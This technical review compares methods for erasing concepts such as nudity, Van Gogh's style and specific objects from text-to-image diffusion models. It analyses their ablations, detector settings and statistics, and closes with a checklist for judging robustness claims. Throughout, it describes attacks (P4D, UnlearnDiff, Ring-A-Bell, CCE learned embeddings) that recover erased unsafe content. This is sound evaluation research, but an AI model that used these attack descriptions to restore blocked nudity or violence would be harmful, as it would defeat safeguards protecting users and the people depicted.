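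| Erased class | Original model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 88.8 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 88.4 |
| ship | 90.4 | 86.7 | 87.3 | 88.2 |
| automobile | 87.2 | 79.8 | 79.1 | 81.3 |
| cat | 87.9 | 71.8 | 82.0 | 80.4 |
| deer | 86.7 | 68.0 | 78.0 | 76.7 |
| dog | 87.4 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 74.7 |
| average of all ten | 87.9 | 75.9 | 81.6 | 82.1 |

Receler erased airplanes with almost no effect on the other classes, but erasing dogs lowered the score on the other classes by 12.7 points. Five of those nine classes are also animals. UCE preserved the other classes better than Receler did when cats, deer or dogs were erased. Receler could also be trained on pictures of similar concepts, with an empty mask, to give the eraser examples of what to leave unchanged.

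### What the penalty contributes

Huang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with different parts of Receler switched off. "Paraphrase failure" is the percentage of images from paraphrased prompts that still showed the erased class, so lower is better. Locality is the percentage from the previous table, so higher is better.

| Version | Paraphrase failure | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.9 | 87.9 |
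| Fine-tuning all weights with the ESD loss | 39.4 | 75.2 |
| Eraser only | 34.9 | 77.4 |
| Eraser and regularization | 26.3 | 79.8 |
| Eraser and adversarial prompts | 20.9 | 76.2 |
| Eraser with both | 17.6 | 82.1 |

Regularization raised locality by 2.4 points without adversarial prompts and by 5.9 points with them. Each locality figure comes from 4,500 images, so 5.9 points is about 265 images, which is unlikely to be chance. Without regularization, adding adversarial prompts to the eraser lowered locality by 1.2 points, or 54 images, which might be chance.

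Regularization also made the erasure more robust. Without adversarial prompts, it cut paraphrase failure from 34.9% to 26.3%, or about 130 fewer images out of 1,500. It isn't obvious why a penalty meant to protect other content would do this. One explanation is that a bare eraser can lower its loss by changing the streets and car parks that usually accompany the word "car". A paraphrase that puts the car in a desert would then still produce a car. If the penalty discourages changes to the background, the eraser has to change the car itself, which appears in every paraphrase. Splitting the paraphrases into usual and unusual settings would test this, since the improvement should be larger for the unusual ones.

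On everyday captions, a Receler model with nudity erased had an FID of 14.10 and a CLIP score of 31.02, compared with 14.27 and 31.32 for the original model and 15.31 and 30.24 for ESD. Receler also freezes the original weights, so these results can't be attributed to the mask alone.

### Limiting changes to the weights

RACE has no mask and no frozen weights to fall back on. As an optional extra, Kim and colleagues add a penalty on the distance between the edited weights θ and the original weights θ\*:

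RACE loss + λ‖θ − θ\*‖₁

The second term is the sum of the absolute changes in all the weights, and λ is 0.1. The table shows the effect of this term on a model with nudity erased.

| Measure | ESD | RACE | RACE with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiff ASR | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| P4D ASR | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| ASR on ordinary nudity prompts | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| FID | 18.88 | 25.16 | 24.42 |
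| CLIP score | 0.793 | 0.745 | 0.759 |

The penalty undid much of RACE's gain in robustness but recovered little image quality. RACE had lowered UnlearnDiff's success rate by 33 points relative to ESD, and the penalty raised it again by 15. It recovered only 0.74 of the 6.28 points by which RACE had worsened FID, and less than a third of the loss in CLIP score. This is probably because the penalty treats all weight changes alike, so it restrains the changes needed to erase nudity as much as those that accidentally spoil pictures of bicycles. Kim's group reports results for only one value of λ, and a weaker penalty might give a better balance.

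AEGIS also tries to keep the weights near their original values, but it interferes only when an erasing step would carry them further away. Let d be the current displacement θ − θ\*, and let g be the gradient of the erasing loss. The optimiser moves the weights in the direction −g. If the product ⟨g, d⟩ is negative, that step leads away from the original model, and Li and colleagues replace g with

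ĝ = g − ω (⟨g, d⟩ / ‖d‖²) d

where ω is a strength between 0 and 1.

Suppose the model had only two weights, with d = (2, 0) and g = (−3, −4). The plain step would go in the direction (3, 4), which increases the first weight's displacement. Since ⟨g, d⟩ is −6 and ‖d‖² is 4, the new gradient at ω = 1 is (−3, −4) + 1.5 × (2, 0) = (0, −4). This removes the outward part of the step and keeps the sideways part. At ω = 0.5, half of the outward part would remain. If ⟨g, d⟩ is zero or positive, AEGIS does not change the step.

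Projecting at full strength from the start could stall the erasure. After the first plain gradient step, d points exactly along −g, so if the next gradient pointed the same way, the projection would cancel the whole step. AEGIS therefore starts with ω at 0 and is meant to raise it towards 1 during training. The printed update rule appears to do the opposite, because it lowers ω when two successive gradients both conflict with d. That sign is worth checking against the public code before reimplementing AEGIS from the paper.

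Li and colleagues tested several variants with nudity as the target. The original model's FID was 16.70.

| Variant | UnlearnDiff ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty without projection | 26.24% | 19.84 | 0.284 |
| Projection with ω fixed at 1 | 14.08% | 17.31 | 0.308 |
| Extra training on COCO object data, with no weight penalty | 9.93% | 18.15 | 0.295 |
| Full AEGIS | 8.45% | 17.43 | 0.305 |

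The plain penalty did worse than projection on every measure, which is consistent with RACE's results. A differently weighted penalty might have narrowed the gap. The variant trained on COCO data was nearly as robust as projection but had worse image quality. Li's group argues that a small set of images can't represent everything the original model learned, and that training on them may restore traces of the erased concept.

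The paper also offers a proof that projection helps to preserve the model. For this weight penalty, the theorem's conditions would require a learning rate of at least 2, but the experiments used 0.00001. Simple geometry gives a weaker but more useful result, which is that with plain gradient descent, a fully projected step always ends closer to the original weights than the unprojected erasing step would. Weights close to the originals don't guarantee good pictures, so the FID figures are the better evidence.

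### STEREO's anchor prompts

Unlike a weight penalty, STEREO's final objective specifies what the model should draw when someone asks for the erased concept. It does this with anchor prompts such as "parachute in the sky", where the aim is for the model to still draw the sky but leave out the parachute.

The objective builds on compositional guidance, an existing technique for combining several prompts in one image. It corresponds to a modified version of the probability behind ESD:

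P′(x) ∝ P(x) × P(a | x)^w / [P(p₁ | x) × … × P(p_K | x)]^(w/K)

Here a is the anchor prompt, p₁ to p_K are the adversarial prompts from the first stage, and w sets the strength. Images that fit the anchor become more likely, and images that fit the adversarial prompts become less likely. Applying Bayes's rule, taking logarithms and differentiating, as in the derivation of ESD, gives

target = ε\*(zₜ, t) + w[ε\*(zₜ, a, t) − ε\*(zₜ, t)] − (w/K) Σₖ [ε\*(zₜ, pₖ, t) − ε\*(zₜ, t)]

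Srivatsan and colleagues write w as η − 1 and set η to 2, so w is 1. The unconditional terms inside the brackets then cancel:

target = unconditional + anchor − average of the adversarial predictions

The unconditional value in the earlier example was 0.2. If "parachute" adds 0.3 and "in the sky" adds 0.1, the anchor gives 0.6 and an adversarial prompt for parachutes gives 0.5. The target is then 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is the unconditional value plus the 0.1 from "in the sky". ESD's target for the same concept would be −0.1, so STEREO requires a much smaller change. Real predictions don't add up this neatly, but the example shows why STEREO's objective should do less damage to other content.

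STEREO also averages over the adversarial prompts so that the push away from the concept doesn't overwhelm the anchor. If the objective summed them instead, two prompts would give a target of 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0, and each additional prompt would lower it further.

The published version also splits each bracketed difference into a part parallel to the prediction and a part perpendicular to it, and gives the parallel part its own weight. This technique comes from adaptive projected guidance, a method for avoiding the garish colours that strong guidance can produce. With the split, the cancellation above holds only approximately.

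At each training step, the code picks one anchor and one stored prompt at random. The U-Net learns to produce the target but receives the stored prompt, not the anchor, so it has little information about the target's setting. Under a squared-error loss, its best prediction is therefore an average over the possible settings. With only one anchor, such as a nude figure in tall grass, every prompt for the erased concept leads to the same field of grass.

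### How much robustness comes from the anchors

To see what the objective contributes when erasing nudity, Srivatsan and colleagues replaced it with two older objectives while still training on the stored adversarial prompts. One was ESD's negative guidance. The other came from Ablating Concepts (AC), which trains the model to treat the target as a more general concept, for example by drawing an ordinary cat when the prompt says "grumpy cat".

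| Final objective | CCE ASR | Ring-A-Bell ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 35.78% | 0.00% | 38.06 | 26.25 |
| AC | 86.31% | 10.52% | 19.85 | 29.93 |
| STEREO | 4.21% | 2.10% | 15.07 | 30.23 |

AC kept the pictures usable, but CCE succeeded against it even more often than against plain AC, which uses no adversarial prompts and had an ASR of 66.31%. ESD was more robust but ruined the pictures. STEREO's objective had a better FID than both and resisted CCE better. The ESD row is identical in the 2024 and 2025 versions of the paper, although their final methods use different numbers of stored prompts, so this comparison may not use the same number for every objective.

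Surprisingly, the gentlest target gave the most robust model. The experiment on the number of anchors suggests that variety is part of the reason. All four models used two learned adversarial prompts.

| Anchor prompts | CCE ASR | Images showing nudity, out of 95 | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.05% | 39 | 17.28 | 29.80 |
| 5 | 32.63% | 31 | 16.62 | 29.63 |
| 100 | 17.89% | 17 | 16.23 | 29.95 |
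| 200 | 4.21% | 4 | 15.70 | 30.23 |

More anchors improved FID slightly and robustness greatly. With 200 anchors but no learned prompts, CCE succeeded 46.31% of the time, about as often as with learned prompts alone, so the robustness comes from combining the two. More varied anchors may train the U-Net to remove nudity in many kinds of scene, which leaves a new embedding fewer scenes to exploit. Ring-A-Bell succeeded on only one or two images at every setting, so the anchors matter mainly against learned embeddings.

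The improvement in the last step of the table looks suspiciously large. The final erasure has only 200 updates, each with one random anchor, so a list of 200 supplies about 127 different anchors and a list of 100 about 87. Those 40 extra anchors apparently prevented 13 of the remaining 17 failures. As with the stored prompts, one less successful CCE run could explain some of the improvement. The trend across all four rows is more convincing than the size of the final drop.

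The quality of the anchors may matter as much as their number. Srivatsan's group asked GPT-4 for 200 sentences that place the concept in varied and factually correct backgrounds. The nudity examples do this well, with barns, cliffs and sand dunes. Some of the tench sentences instead describe the fish's olive-green colour or "smooth, mucus-covered skin". Subtracting "tench" from such a sentence could still train the model to preserve those features. The Van Gogh anchors are titles such as *Sunflowers* and *Irises* followed by his name. The original model may associate these titles so closely with his paintings that some of his style remains after the subtraction. Generating a few images from the combined target before training would reveal both problems.

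Anchors also protect only the settings in which the concept appears. None of the tench sentences trains the model to keep drawing carp. The paper's examples of preserved content are a cassette player after erasing the tench and a Vermeer portrait after erasing Van Gogh, neither of which is closely related to the erased concept.

### Narrow concepts and their neighbours

Preserving closely related concepts matters most when the target is a single character, person or breed. A developer who erases Grumpy Cat, for example, wants to keep other cats. *SuMa* (Nguyen, Tran and Pham, 2025) maps such a target onto the nearest more general concept, relying on the fact that textual inversion learns general concepts before specific ones. A token for Grumpy Cat tends to produce some sort of cat after 50 steps, and produces Grumpy Cat after 500.

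SuMa erases the concept with AC, runs textual inversion, and saves both the early token and the final one. It then erases the final token and repeats the process. SuMa passes the saved tokens through the text encoder and a cross-attention layer's key matrix W. The resulting vectors from the final tokens span the target subspace, which covers different ways to express Grumpy Cat. Those from the early tokens span the reference subspace, which covers cats more generally. SuMa does the same with the value matrix.

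If the columns of V are the reference vectors, the matrix

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

projects any vector onto the reference subspace. Training changes W to reduce

Σⱼ ‖Wuⱼ − PWuⱼ‖² + Σⱼ ‖Wvⱼ − PWvⱼ‖²

where uⱼ and vⱼ are the encoded final and early tokens. Suppose keys have three coordinates and the reference subspace covers the first two. If Grumpy Cat's key is (2, 1, 3), its projection is (2, 1, 0) and its loss is 9. Training shrinks the third coordinate, which removes what makes the key specific to Grumpy Cat and keeps what it shares with other cats. The second sum is there to hold the reference concepts in place.

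These two sums aren't enough on their own, because setting W to zero would make both of them zero, and the second still allows "cat" to move anywhere within the reference subspace. SuMa therefore adds the AC loss, which matches the noise prediction for the target to the one for its general term. CCE recovered Elon Musk in 73% of images with the subspace loss alone and in 9% with both losses.

| Target | CCE ASR | FID (original model: 17.04) |
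|---|---|---|
| Dog breed, garbage truck and golf ball | 12% | 18.33 |
| Three celebrities | 9% | 17.94 |
| Van Gogh | 5% | 17.18 |
| Grumpy Cat, Mickey Mouse and R2D2 | 17% | 22.34 |

When Nguyen and colleagues pushed the target subspace away instead of mapping it somewhere, the CCE attack succeeded slightly less often, but the images got worse. For Van Gogh, the attack's success rate fell from 5% to 3%, while FID rose from 17.18 to 20.27.

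For the three characters, taking the early token at step 70 instead of step 50 improved FID from 22.34 to 17.74, but the CCE attack then succeeded 83% of the time because the token already resembled the target. The starting word may also matter. Textual inversion began from "toy", and SuMa turned Grumpy Cat into what the paper describes as a cat toy.

The FID figures don't measure whether the model can still generate other cats after Grumpy Cat is erased, and the paper supports that claim mainly with sample images. A direct test would be to generate a few hundred images each of Siamese, Persian and tabby cats after the erasure and count how many a classifier still recognises.

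SuMa doesn't work well for nudity because the early tokens already produce nudity, so there is no harmless reference subspace to map onto. Nguyen's group used the pushing version for nudity instead, which held CCE to 12% but raised FID to 22.12.

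## What each paper's robustness figures show

Receler, RACE and STEREO all resisted attack much better than ESD in their own papers' tests. But the papers used different attacks, prompts and detectors, so a lower percentage in one paper doesn't necessarily mean a more robust model.

### Receler against paraphrases and text-prompt attacks

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested Receler mainly on prompts paraphrased by ChatGPT. These still produced the erased object 17.6% of the time, compared with 39.9% for ESD. They also ran P4D, which optimises a prompt until the erased model's noise prediction matches the original model's. The table gives the share of images in which the concept came back.

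| Target of P4D | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten CIFAR-10 classes, average | 48.1% | 53.8% | 13.7% |
| Nudity | 54.3% | 51.9% | 31.2% |

Receler's average for objects combines results ranging from 1.3% for deer to 37.6% for automobiles. On trucks, UCE did slightly better than Receler (20.7% against 23.3%).

P4D recovered objects from Receler less often than the paraphrases did, which is odd for an attack. With ESD and UCE, it recovered them more often than the paraphrases did. The likely reason is that Receler had already trained against something close to P4D. Its inner search minimises almost the same loss and takes its learning rate and weight decay from P4D.

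The final version of the paper adds the Ring-A-Bell attack, which recovered nudity in 1.1% of Receler's images and 55.8% of ESD's. For violence, though, the attack succeeded against Receler 59.2% of the time. Receler also did less well on broad categories without an attack. On I2P prompts covering seven kinds of inappropriate content, detectors flagged 27.0% of Receler's images, against 32.8% of ESD's and 48.9% of the original model's. For hate, ESD had a lower rate than Receler (26.8% against 28.6%).

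### RACE on seven concepts

In 2024, Kim and colleagues attacked ESD and RACE models with seven different concepts erased. Each cell below gives the ESD figure, then the RACE figure.

| Erased concept | UnlearnDiff ASR | P4D ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 36%, 4% | 26%, 0% | 19.16, 20.65 |
| nudity | 80%, 47% | 75%, 49% | 18.88, 25.16 |
| church | 68%, 38% | 58%, 26% | 19.68, 23.92 |
| parachute | 60%, 38% | 48%, 24% | 19.72, 26.42 |
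| violence | 79%, 68% | 84%, 75% | 21.55, 28.71 |
| golf ball | 16%, 6% | 16%, 10% | 20.64, 25.38 |
| illegal act | 85%, 80% | 89%, 85% | 21.50, 24.87 |

RACE lowered every attack success rate, but the size of the reduction and the loss of image quality (a higher FID) vary a lot. For Van Gogh, it stopped nearly all attacks with only a small rise in FID. For nudity, UnlearnDiff still worked on about 67 of the 142 prompts, and FID rose by a third. Violence had the largest rise in FID (7.16), though its attack success rate fell by only 11 points.

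Some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. With 98 prompts for illegal acts, the fall from 85% to 80% is about five images. Every rate for styles and objects is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 prompts for each. If so, the golf-ball result is a fall from eight images to three.

The claim that RACE also resists black-box attacks depends on its low ASR under PEZ, an attack that was too weak to test the claim. Against ESD, PEZ succeeded less often than ordinary prompts for all seven concepts. For nudity, PEZ had an ASR of 8%, while the ordinary prompts produced nudity 14% of the time.

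### STEREO and the CCE attack

Srivatsan and colleagues tested more methods and added CCE to the text-prompt attacks. The table gives the ASR for six of their models, from the 2025 version of the paper. RECE and AdvUnlearn are other methods designed to resist attack.

| Model | Nudity, UnlearnDiff | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Nudity, CCE | Van Gogh, CCE | Tench, CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.27% | 90.52% | 94.73% | 68.00% | 97.20% |
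| ESD | 43.15% | 35.79% | 86.31% | 28.00% | 98.80% |
| RACE | 30.68% | 11.57% | 83.15% | 95.60% | 92.60% |
| RECE | 53.08% | 9.47% | 46.31% | 55.20% | 93.60% |
| AdvUnlearn | 3.40% | 0.00% | 66.31% | 51.80% | 91.00% |
| STEREO | 4.21% | 2.10% | 4.21% | 17.00% | 9.78% |

AdvUnlearn did about as well as STEREO against both text-prompt attacks, but it produced nudity in two thirds of images under CCE. So a model can block nearly every text-prompt attack and still be easy to break with a learned embedding. The paper's headline figure, an 88.89% average improvement in robustness over earlier methods, hides this because it combines tasks and baselines.

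Access to the model's weights doesn't always make an attack stronger. AC, for example, had an ASR of 25.80% under UnlearnDiff, which uses the weights, and 89.47% under Ring-A-Bell, which doesn't.

For Van Gogh, STEREO's lead is smaller than it appears in the main comparison, because the figure for its closest competitor, ESD's 28.00%, is only in the supplement. RACE's 95.60% is strange because it is well above the original model's 68.00%, and erasing Van Gogh is unlikely to have made the model better at imitating him. CCE learns a separate vector for each model, and the one it learned for RACE may have worked better.

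### Why the figures can't move between papers

ESD appears in all three papers, so its scores show how much the test conditions matter. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduced AdvUnlearn, gives a fourth set of results.

| Attack on ESD | Receler paper | RACE paper | AdvUnlearn paper | STEREO paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
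| UnlearnDiff, nudity | – | 80% | 73.24% | 43.15% |
| P4D, nudity | 54.3% | 75% | – | – |
| Ring-A-Bell, nudity | 55.8% | – | – | 35.79% |
| UnlearnDiff, Van Gogh | – | 36% | 36% | 36% |

Comparing RACE's 47% ASR from its own paper with STEREO's 4.21% from Srivatsan and colleagues' paper exaggerates the gap between the two methods. In Srivatsan and colleagues' test, RACE had an ASR of 30.68%, and even plain ESD's was below 47%.

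The identical results for Van Gogh suggest that different groups can reproduce an attack when they use similar prompts and classifiers. For nudity, Kim and colleagues used 142 prompts and Srivatsan and colleagues used 95, so the two sets may differ in difficulty. That can't fully explain the different results, because both Ring-A-Bell figures fit a set of 95 prompts, with 53 successes in one paper and 34 in the other. The groups may also have used different detection rules, ESD models or attack settings.

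Dividing each score by ESD's doesn't make results comparable between papers. UnlearnDiff's success rate against RACE was 59% of its rate against ESD in the RACE paper, but 71% in the STEREO paper. For AdvUnlearn, the ratio was 29% in its own paper and 8% in the STEREO paper.

Even within the STEREO paper, the UnlearnDiff figures may not all cover the same prompts. With 95 prompts, every rate should be a multiple of 1/95, as STEREO's 4.21% is. But RACE's 30.68% and AdvUnlearn's 3.40% match 27 and 3 successes out of 88. The paper doesn't explain this, but some attack runs may not have finished. If seven prompts are missing, AdvUnlearn's rate on the full set could be between 3.2% and 10.5%.

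The papers also don't compare all three methods directly. Kim and colleagues compare RACE only with ESD, and argue that Receler's adversarial training is specific to its added module. Srivatsan and colleagues discuss Receler but leave it out of their experiments. Huang and colleagues report only text-prompt attacks, so their results don't show how Receler would do against CCE.

### What the detector counts as nudity

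NudeNet detects particular body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. Researchers choose which parts count and the minimum score. These choices vary across three papers from 2026: *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, *Beyond Text Prompts* and *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*.

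| Source | Minimum score | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 0.2 | Eight categories, including armpits, belly and feet |
| Kim and colleagues | Unstated | Unstated |
| Srivatsan and colleagues | Unstated | Anus, female breast, female genitalia, male genitalia |
| *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* | 0.45 | Any exposed body part, following UnlearnDiff |
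| *Beyond Text Prompts* | 0.6 | Nine categories, including armpits, belly and feet |
| *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* | 0.7 | The same four as Srivatsan and colleagues |

Receler's advantage over ESD on ordinary I2P prompts depends on which body parts are counted. The 2023 version of the Receler paper reports 353 exposed body parts for Receler and 382 for ESD. Armpits, bellies and feet account for 199 of Receler's detections and 242 of ESD's. If only female breasts and genitalia are counted, the totals are 105 for Receler and 104 for ESD. Srivatsan and colleagues count nearly the same categories, but they also include the anus, for which Huang and colleagues have no separate category.

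Srivatsan and colleagues report the same kind of count for STEREO, which had nine detections on I2P. They took the baseline figures from the MACE paper, where ESD had 123 detections instead of 382. Nine is very low, but a proper comparison would require running every model through the same detector with the same settings.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *VisualErase* that NudeNet often wrongly flags censored or non-explicit images. In one case, it gave an ASR of 30.5% at a minimum score of 0.45, but a stricter check found none of the target anatomy. NudeNet produced similar false alarms in the *TEA* experiments on images from FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that rates image safety, put the remaining ASR well below 1% for two of the attacks.

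False alarms matter most when the reported rate is low. Three percentage points of false alarms would hardly change an ASR of 80%, but they could account for most of an ASR of 4%.

Raising NudeNet's minimum score reduces false alarms but can also make it miss real nudity. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 because of false alarms at lower settings. At 0.8, NudeNet flagged 63% to 89% of the original model's images, depending on the set of attack prompts. An erased model's ASR is therefore hard to interpret without the original model's rate under the same rule. The paper also points out that a model with a low rate may still fail to draw the rest of the requested scene.

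The criteria for a successful attack on an artistic style also vary. Srivatsan and colleagues count an attack as successful only if Van Gogh is the classifier's top prediction. The brain-localisation paper counts it as successful if the style is among the top ten predictions, so the same images could produce a much higher ASR.

### How uncertain a result of 4.21% is

STEREO's ASR of 4.21% for nudity under CCE is four images out of 95. A different set of 95 prompts could easily have produced two or seven. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for estimating a proportion from a small sample, gives a plausible range:

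(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of images, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 4/95 and n = 95, this becomes

(0.0421 + 0.0202 ± 0.0452) / 1.0404

which gives a range of about 1.6% to 10.3%. RACE's 83.15% is 79 images out of 95, with an interval of about 74% to 89%. The two intervals are far apart, so the choice of prompts can't explain the difference between STEREO and RACE.

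Under Ring-A-Bell, by contrast, the interval is 0% to 3.9% for AdvUnlearn's zero images and 0.6% to 7.4% for STEREO's two. These intervals overlap considerably, so the test doesn't establish which method is better.

The formula also assumes that the images are independent, but the 95 CCE images are not independent because they share one learned embedding. The Van Gogh and tench tests have the same problem. Each uses 500 images, which gives STEREO's Van Gogh result a narrow interval of about 14% to 21%, but all 500 images depend on one vector and one prompt. In a later CCE test, Xiang and colleagues measured STEREO's rate for Van Gogh at 4%, well outside that interval.

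Results also depend on the random noise that starts each image. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) ran 200 prompts on models with nudity erased, first with one noise seed per prompt and then with 20. Receler failed slightly less often than ESD with one seed (7 of 200 images versus 9) but slightly more often with 20 (251 of 4,000 versus 212).

An attacker can also generate more than one image, so the success rate per image is not the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds. If every attempt had an independent 4.21% chance of success, an attacker would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Successes probably cluster on certain prompts and seeds, so the true figure could be quite different.

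### Whether STEREO trained for its own test

STEREO's strongest result is against CCE, an attack that uses almost the same textual inversion as STEREO's own inner search. The STEREO paper gives one group of settings for "textual-inversion attacks" and doesn't list separate ones for CCE. RACE trains on small shifts of the concept's embedding and AdvUnlearn on vectors placed before the prompt, so neither was trained against textual inversion.

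Srivatsan and colleagues used different image galleries for training and testing, so STEREO couldn't succeed just by blocking embeddings tied to particular images. They also left the other attacks out of training. UnlearnDiff still succeeded only 4.21% of the time against STEREO, compared with 43.15% against ESD, and Ring-A-Bell succeeded 2.10% of the time, compared with 35.79%.

Using a separate image gallery for evaluation tests whether STEREO can resist textual inversion with new images, but the attack is still similar to the one used in training. It doesn't test resistance to attacks that search differently, such as by learning several tokens at once or changing the text encoder's output directly. The text-prompt results are better evidence that the robustness generalises, but STEREO has no clear advantage over AdvUnlearn on them.

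STEREO's two learned prompts cut CCE's successes from 44 to 4 out of 95, but Ring-A-Bell's only from 4 to 2. Ring-A-Bell's count was already low, but the learned prompts clearly helped most against CCE, the attack they resemble.

Training against this kind of attack can't explain the whole result, however, because even when Srivatsan and colleagues trained the ESD and AC objectives on the same stored prompts, CCE was far more successful against them than against STEREO. STEREO seems to resist this form of textual inversion much better than the other methods tested, but its resistance to other learned-embedding attacks is uncertain.

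The same concern applies to Receler and RACE, though less strongly. Receler's search resembles P4D, and RACE's search treats the diffusion model as a classifier, as UnlearnDiff does. But P4D and UnlearnDiff must produce real tokens, while Receler and RACE train on vectors that need not match any text, so their training and test attacks differ more than STEREO's do. RACE also improved by 26 points under P4D, not far below its 33-point improvement under UnlearnDiff.

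### A checklist for judging a robustness claim

1. Establish what the attacker can supply and see. Results for typed prompts are relevant to a hosted service. For a model with downloadable weights, look for a white-box test with learned embeddings.

2. Compare the inner search with the test attack. Write down what each one can change, what loss it minimises and how long it runs. If they nearly match, look for another attack that differs in at least the first two respects.

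3. Check that the attack works. It should recover the concept from plain ESD more often than ordinary prompts do. If it can't, a low success rate against the new method means little.

4. Find the detector's categories and minimum score, and the original model's rate under the same rule. Then look through the flagged images for false alarms and a sample of the others for misses.

5. Convert percentages into numbers of images and calculate an interval. If a rate doesn't correspond to a whole number of images, ask the researchers which prompts they left out.

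6. Count the independent attack runs as well as the images. For a learned-embedding attack, ask for several vectors learned from different starting points. For text prompts, ask for several noise seeds per prompt.

7. Compare methods only when one group tested them all under the same conditions. Check whether the group copied any baseline figures from another paper, and look in the supplement for strong baselines missing from the main table.

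8. Make sure that the ASR, FID and locality figures come from the same trained model. A paper can otherwise take its robustness from a strongly erased version and its image quality from a milder one.

9. Look for the result for the concept you need to erase. Receler's Ring-A-Bell results of 1.1% for nudity and 59.2% for violence show how misleading a single headline figure can be.

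## How the methods fare in independent tests

Outside researchers have tested Receler mainly in benchmarks alongside older methods such as ESD and UCE. RACE and STEREO appear mostly as baselines in papers that propose a competing method. Teams proposing their own method have less reason to tune the baselines carefully, and some copy STEREO's published figures instead of rerunning the model.

### Receler on 33 concepts

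Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, compared seven erasure methods on ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten cartoon and game characters, and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violence and disturbing images). A language model wrote about 10,000 prompts per concept, adding details such as clothing, setting and action. The main measures were:

- Target proportion is the share of images from these prompts in which a detector still finds the concept. Lower is better.
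- The attack score is the same share for 1,000 prompts optimised with Ring-A-Bell. Lower is better.
- Pinpoint-ness measures damage to related content. The researchers took the 100 dictionary words that CLIP places closest to the target, generated ten images for each word, and counted how often the requested thing appeared. Higher is better.
- Selective alignment uses prompts that mention the target along with other things, and measures how many of the other things appear. Higher is better.

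Each cell below gives the percentage for the original model, then ESD, then Receler. The figures for unsafe content are averages over five runs.

| Erased concepts | Target proportion | Attack score | Pinpoint-ness | Selective alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| celebrities | 62.8, 8.5, 0.8 | 43.7, 3.6, 0.9 | 48.2, 20.4, 23.0 | 55.5, 53.9, 47.0 |
| styles | 63.8, 9.8, 3.8 | 33.9, 4.7, 2.0 | 69.8, 38.4, 33.7 | 57.0, 55.6, 50.6 |
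| characters | 68.3, 4.7, 2.6 | 39.3, 3.4, 0.9 | 57.8, 32.9, 37.1 | 56.6, 54.8, 51.4 |
| unsafe content | 64.7, 34.4, 27.1 | 80.1, 47.9, 36.5 | 58.9, 12.7, 30.6 | – |

Of the seven methods, Receler left the target in the smallest proportion of images for styles, characters and unsafe content. Three other methods did slightly better for celebrities. The true proportions for styles and characters may be somewhat higher, because the vision-language model used as the detector missed about one in six examples in a separate check.

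Unsafe content was much harder to erase than a named person or character. Receler still produced it in more than a quarter of images, and in more than a third under attack, level with the editing method MACE (35.8%). Moon and colleagues trained one model to erase all three kinds of unsafe content, and the Ring-A-Bell attack recovered nudity from it in 20.6% of images and violence in 51.1%. Huang and colleagues had reported only 1.1% for nudity, but their model erased nothing else and their detector looked for body parts. Moon's group used Q16, a classifier that flags inappropriate images in general.

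### What disappears along with the target

With unsafe content erased, Receler drew the related things about half as often as the original model, and ESD about a fifth as often. UCE kept nearly all of them, with a pinpoint-ness of 55.0%, but erased very little, leaving a target proportion of 60.4%. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers each image away from unwanted content without any training, left about as much unsafe content as ESD (34.0%) and had a pinpoint-ness of 52.7%, but users can switch it off.

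After Receler erased Pikachu, the model drew a banana in one image out of ten, down from eight. Lemons fell from nine to one and yellow birds from ten to one. Moon and colleagues attribute this to these concepts being close in CLIP's embedding space. Erasing Van Gogh reduced Renoir from nine images to none, and erasing unsafe content reduced babies from ten to three. The researchers picked these examples by hand and each is based on ten images, so the averages are better evidence.

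A user would see only that the model can't draw bananas, and no error message would connect this to Pikachu. An auditor wouldn't find the problem from FID either, since the Receler model with Pikachu erased scored 13.27 and the original scored 13.20. To find this kind of damage, an auditor needs a list of related words and images from the original model for comparison.

Receler also had the lowest selective alignment of the seven methods in every category tested. In one example, the prompt described Ariana Grande in a black jumpsuit, with a city skyline and a hot-air balloon behind her. The original model's image included the jumpsuit and the skyline, while Receler's included only the jumpsuit. Users would find that the model ignores parts of a request whenever the request mentions an erased concept. Receler's concept mask is supposed to prevent this, but training on the concept's name alone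 may not be enough for longer prompts.

Receler's average FID for characters in the benchmark, 16.26, probably makes it look worse than it is. The average is high almost entirely because of two of the ten models, SpongeBob at 26.27 and Stitch at 25.46. The other eight average 13.86. Selective Amnesia, a far more damaging method, scores 26.29 and 25.44 on the same two characters, and the two methods' prompt alignment scores for them are also nearly identical. The evaluation probably used Selective Amnesia's images by mistake.

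### Receler against learned embeddings

*M-ErasureBench* uses the ten CIFAR-10 classes and adds the learned-embedding test missing from Receler's own paper. With ordinary prompts, Receler produced the erased class in 15.00% of images, nearly the same as the 14.9% Huang's group found. The Ring-A-Bell attack didn't increase Receler's rate (14.79%), but it raised ESD's from 26.47% to 66.72%. These results support the Receler paper's claim that the method resists text-prompt attacks on objects.

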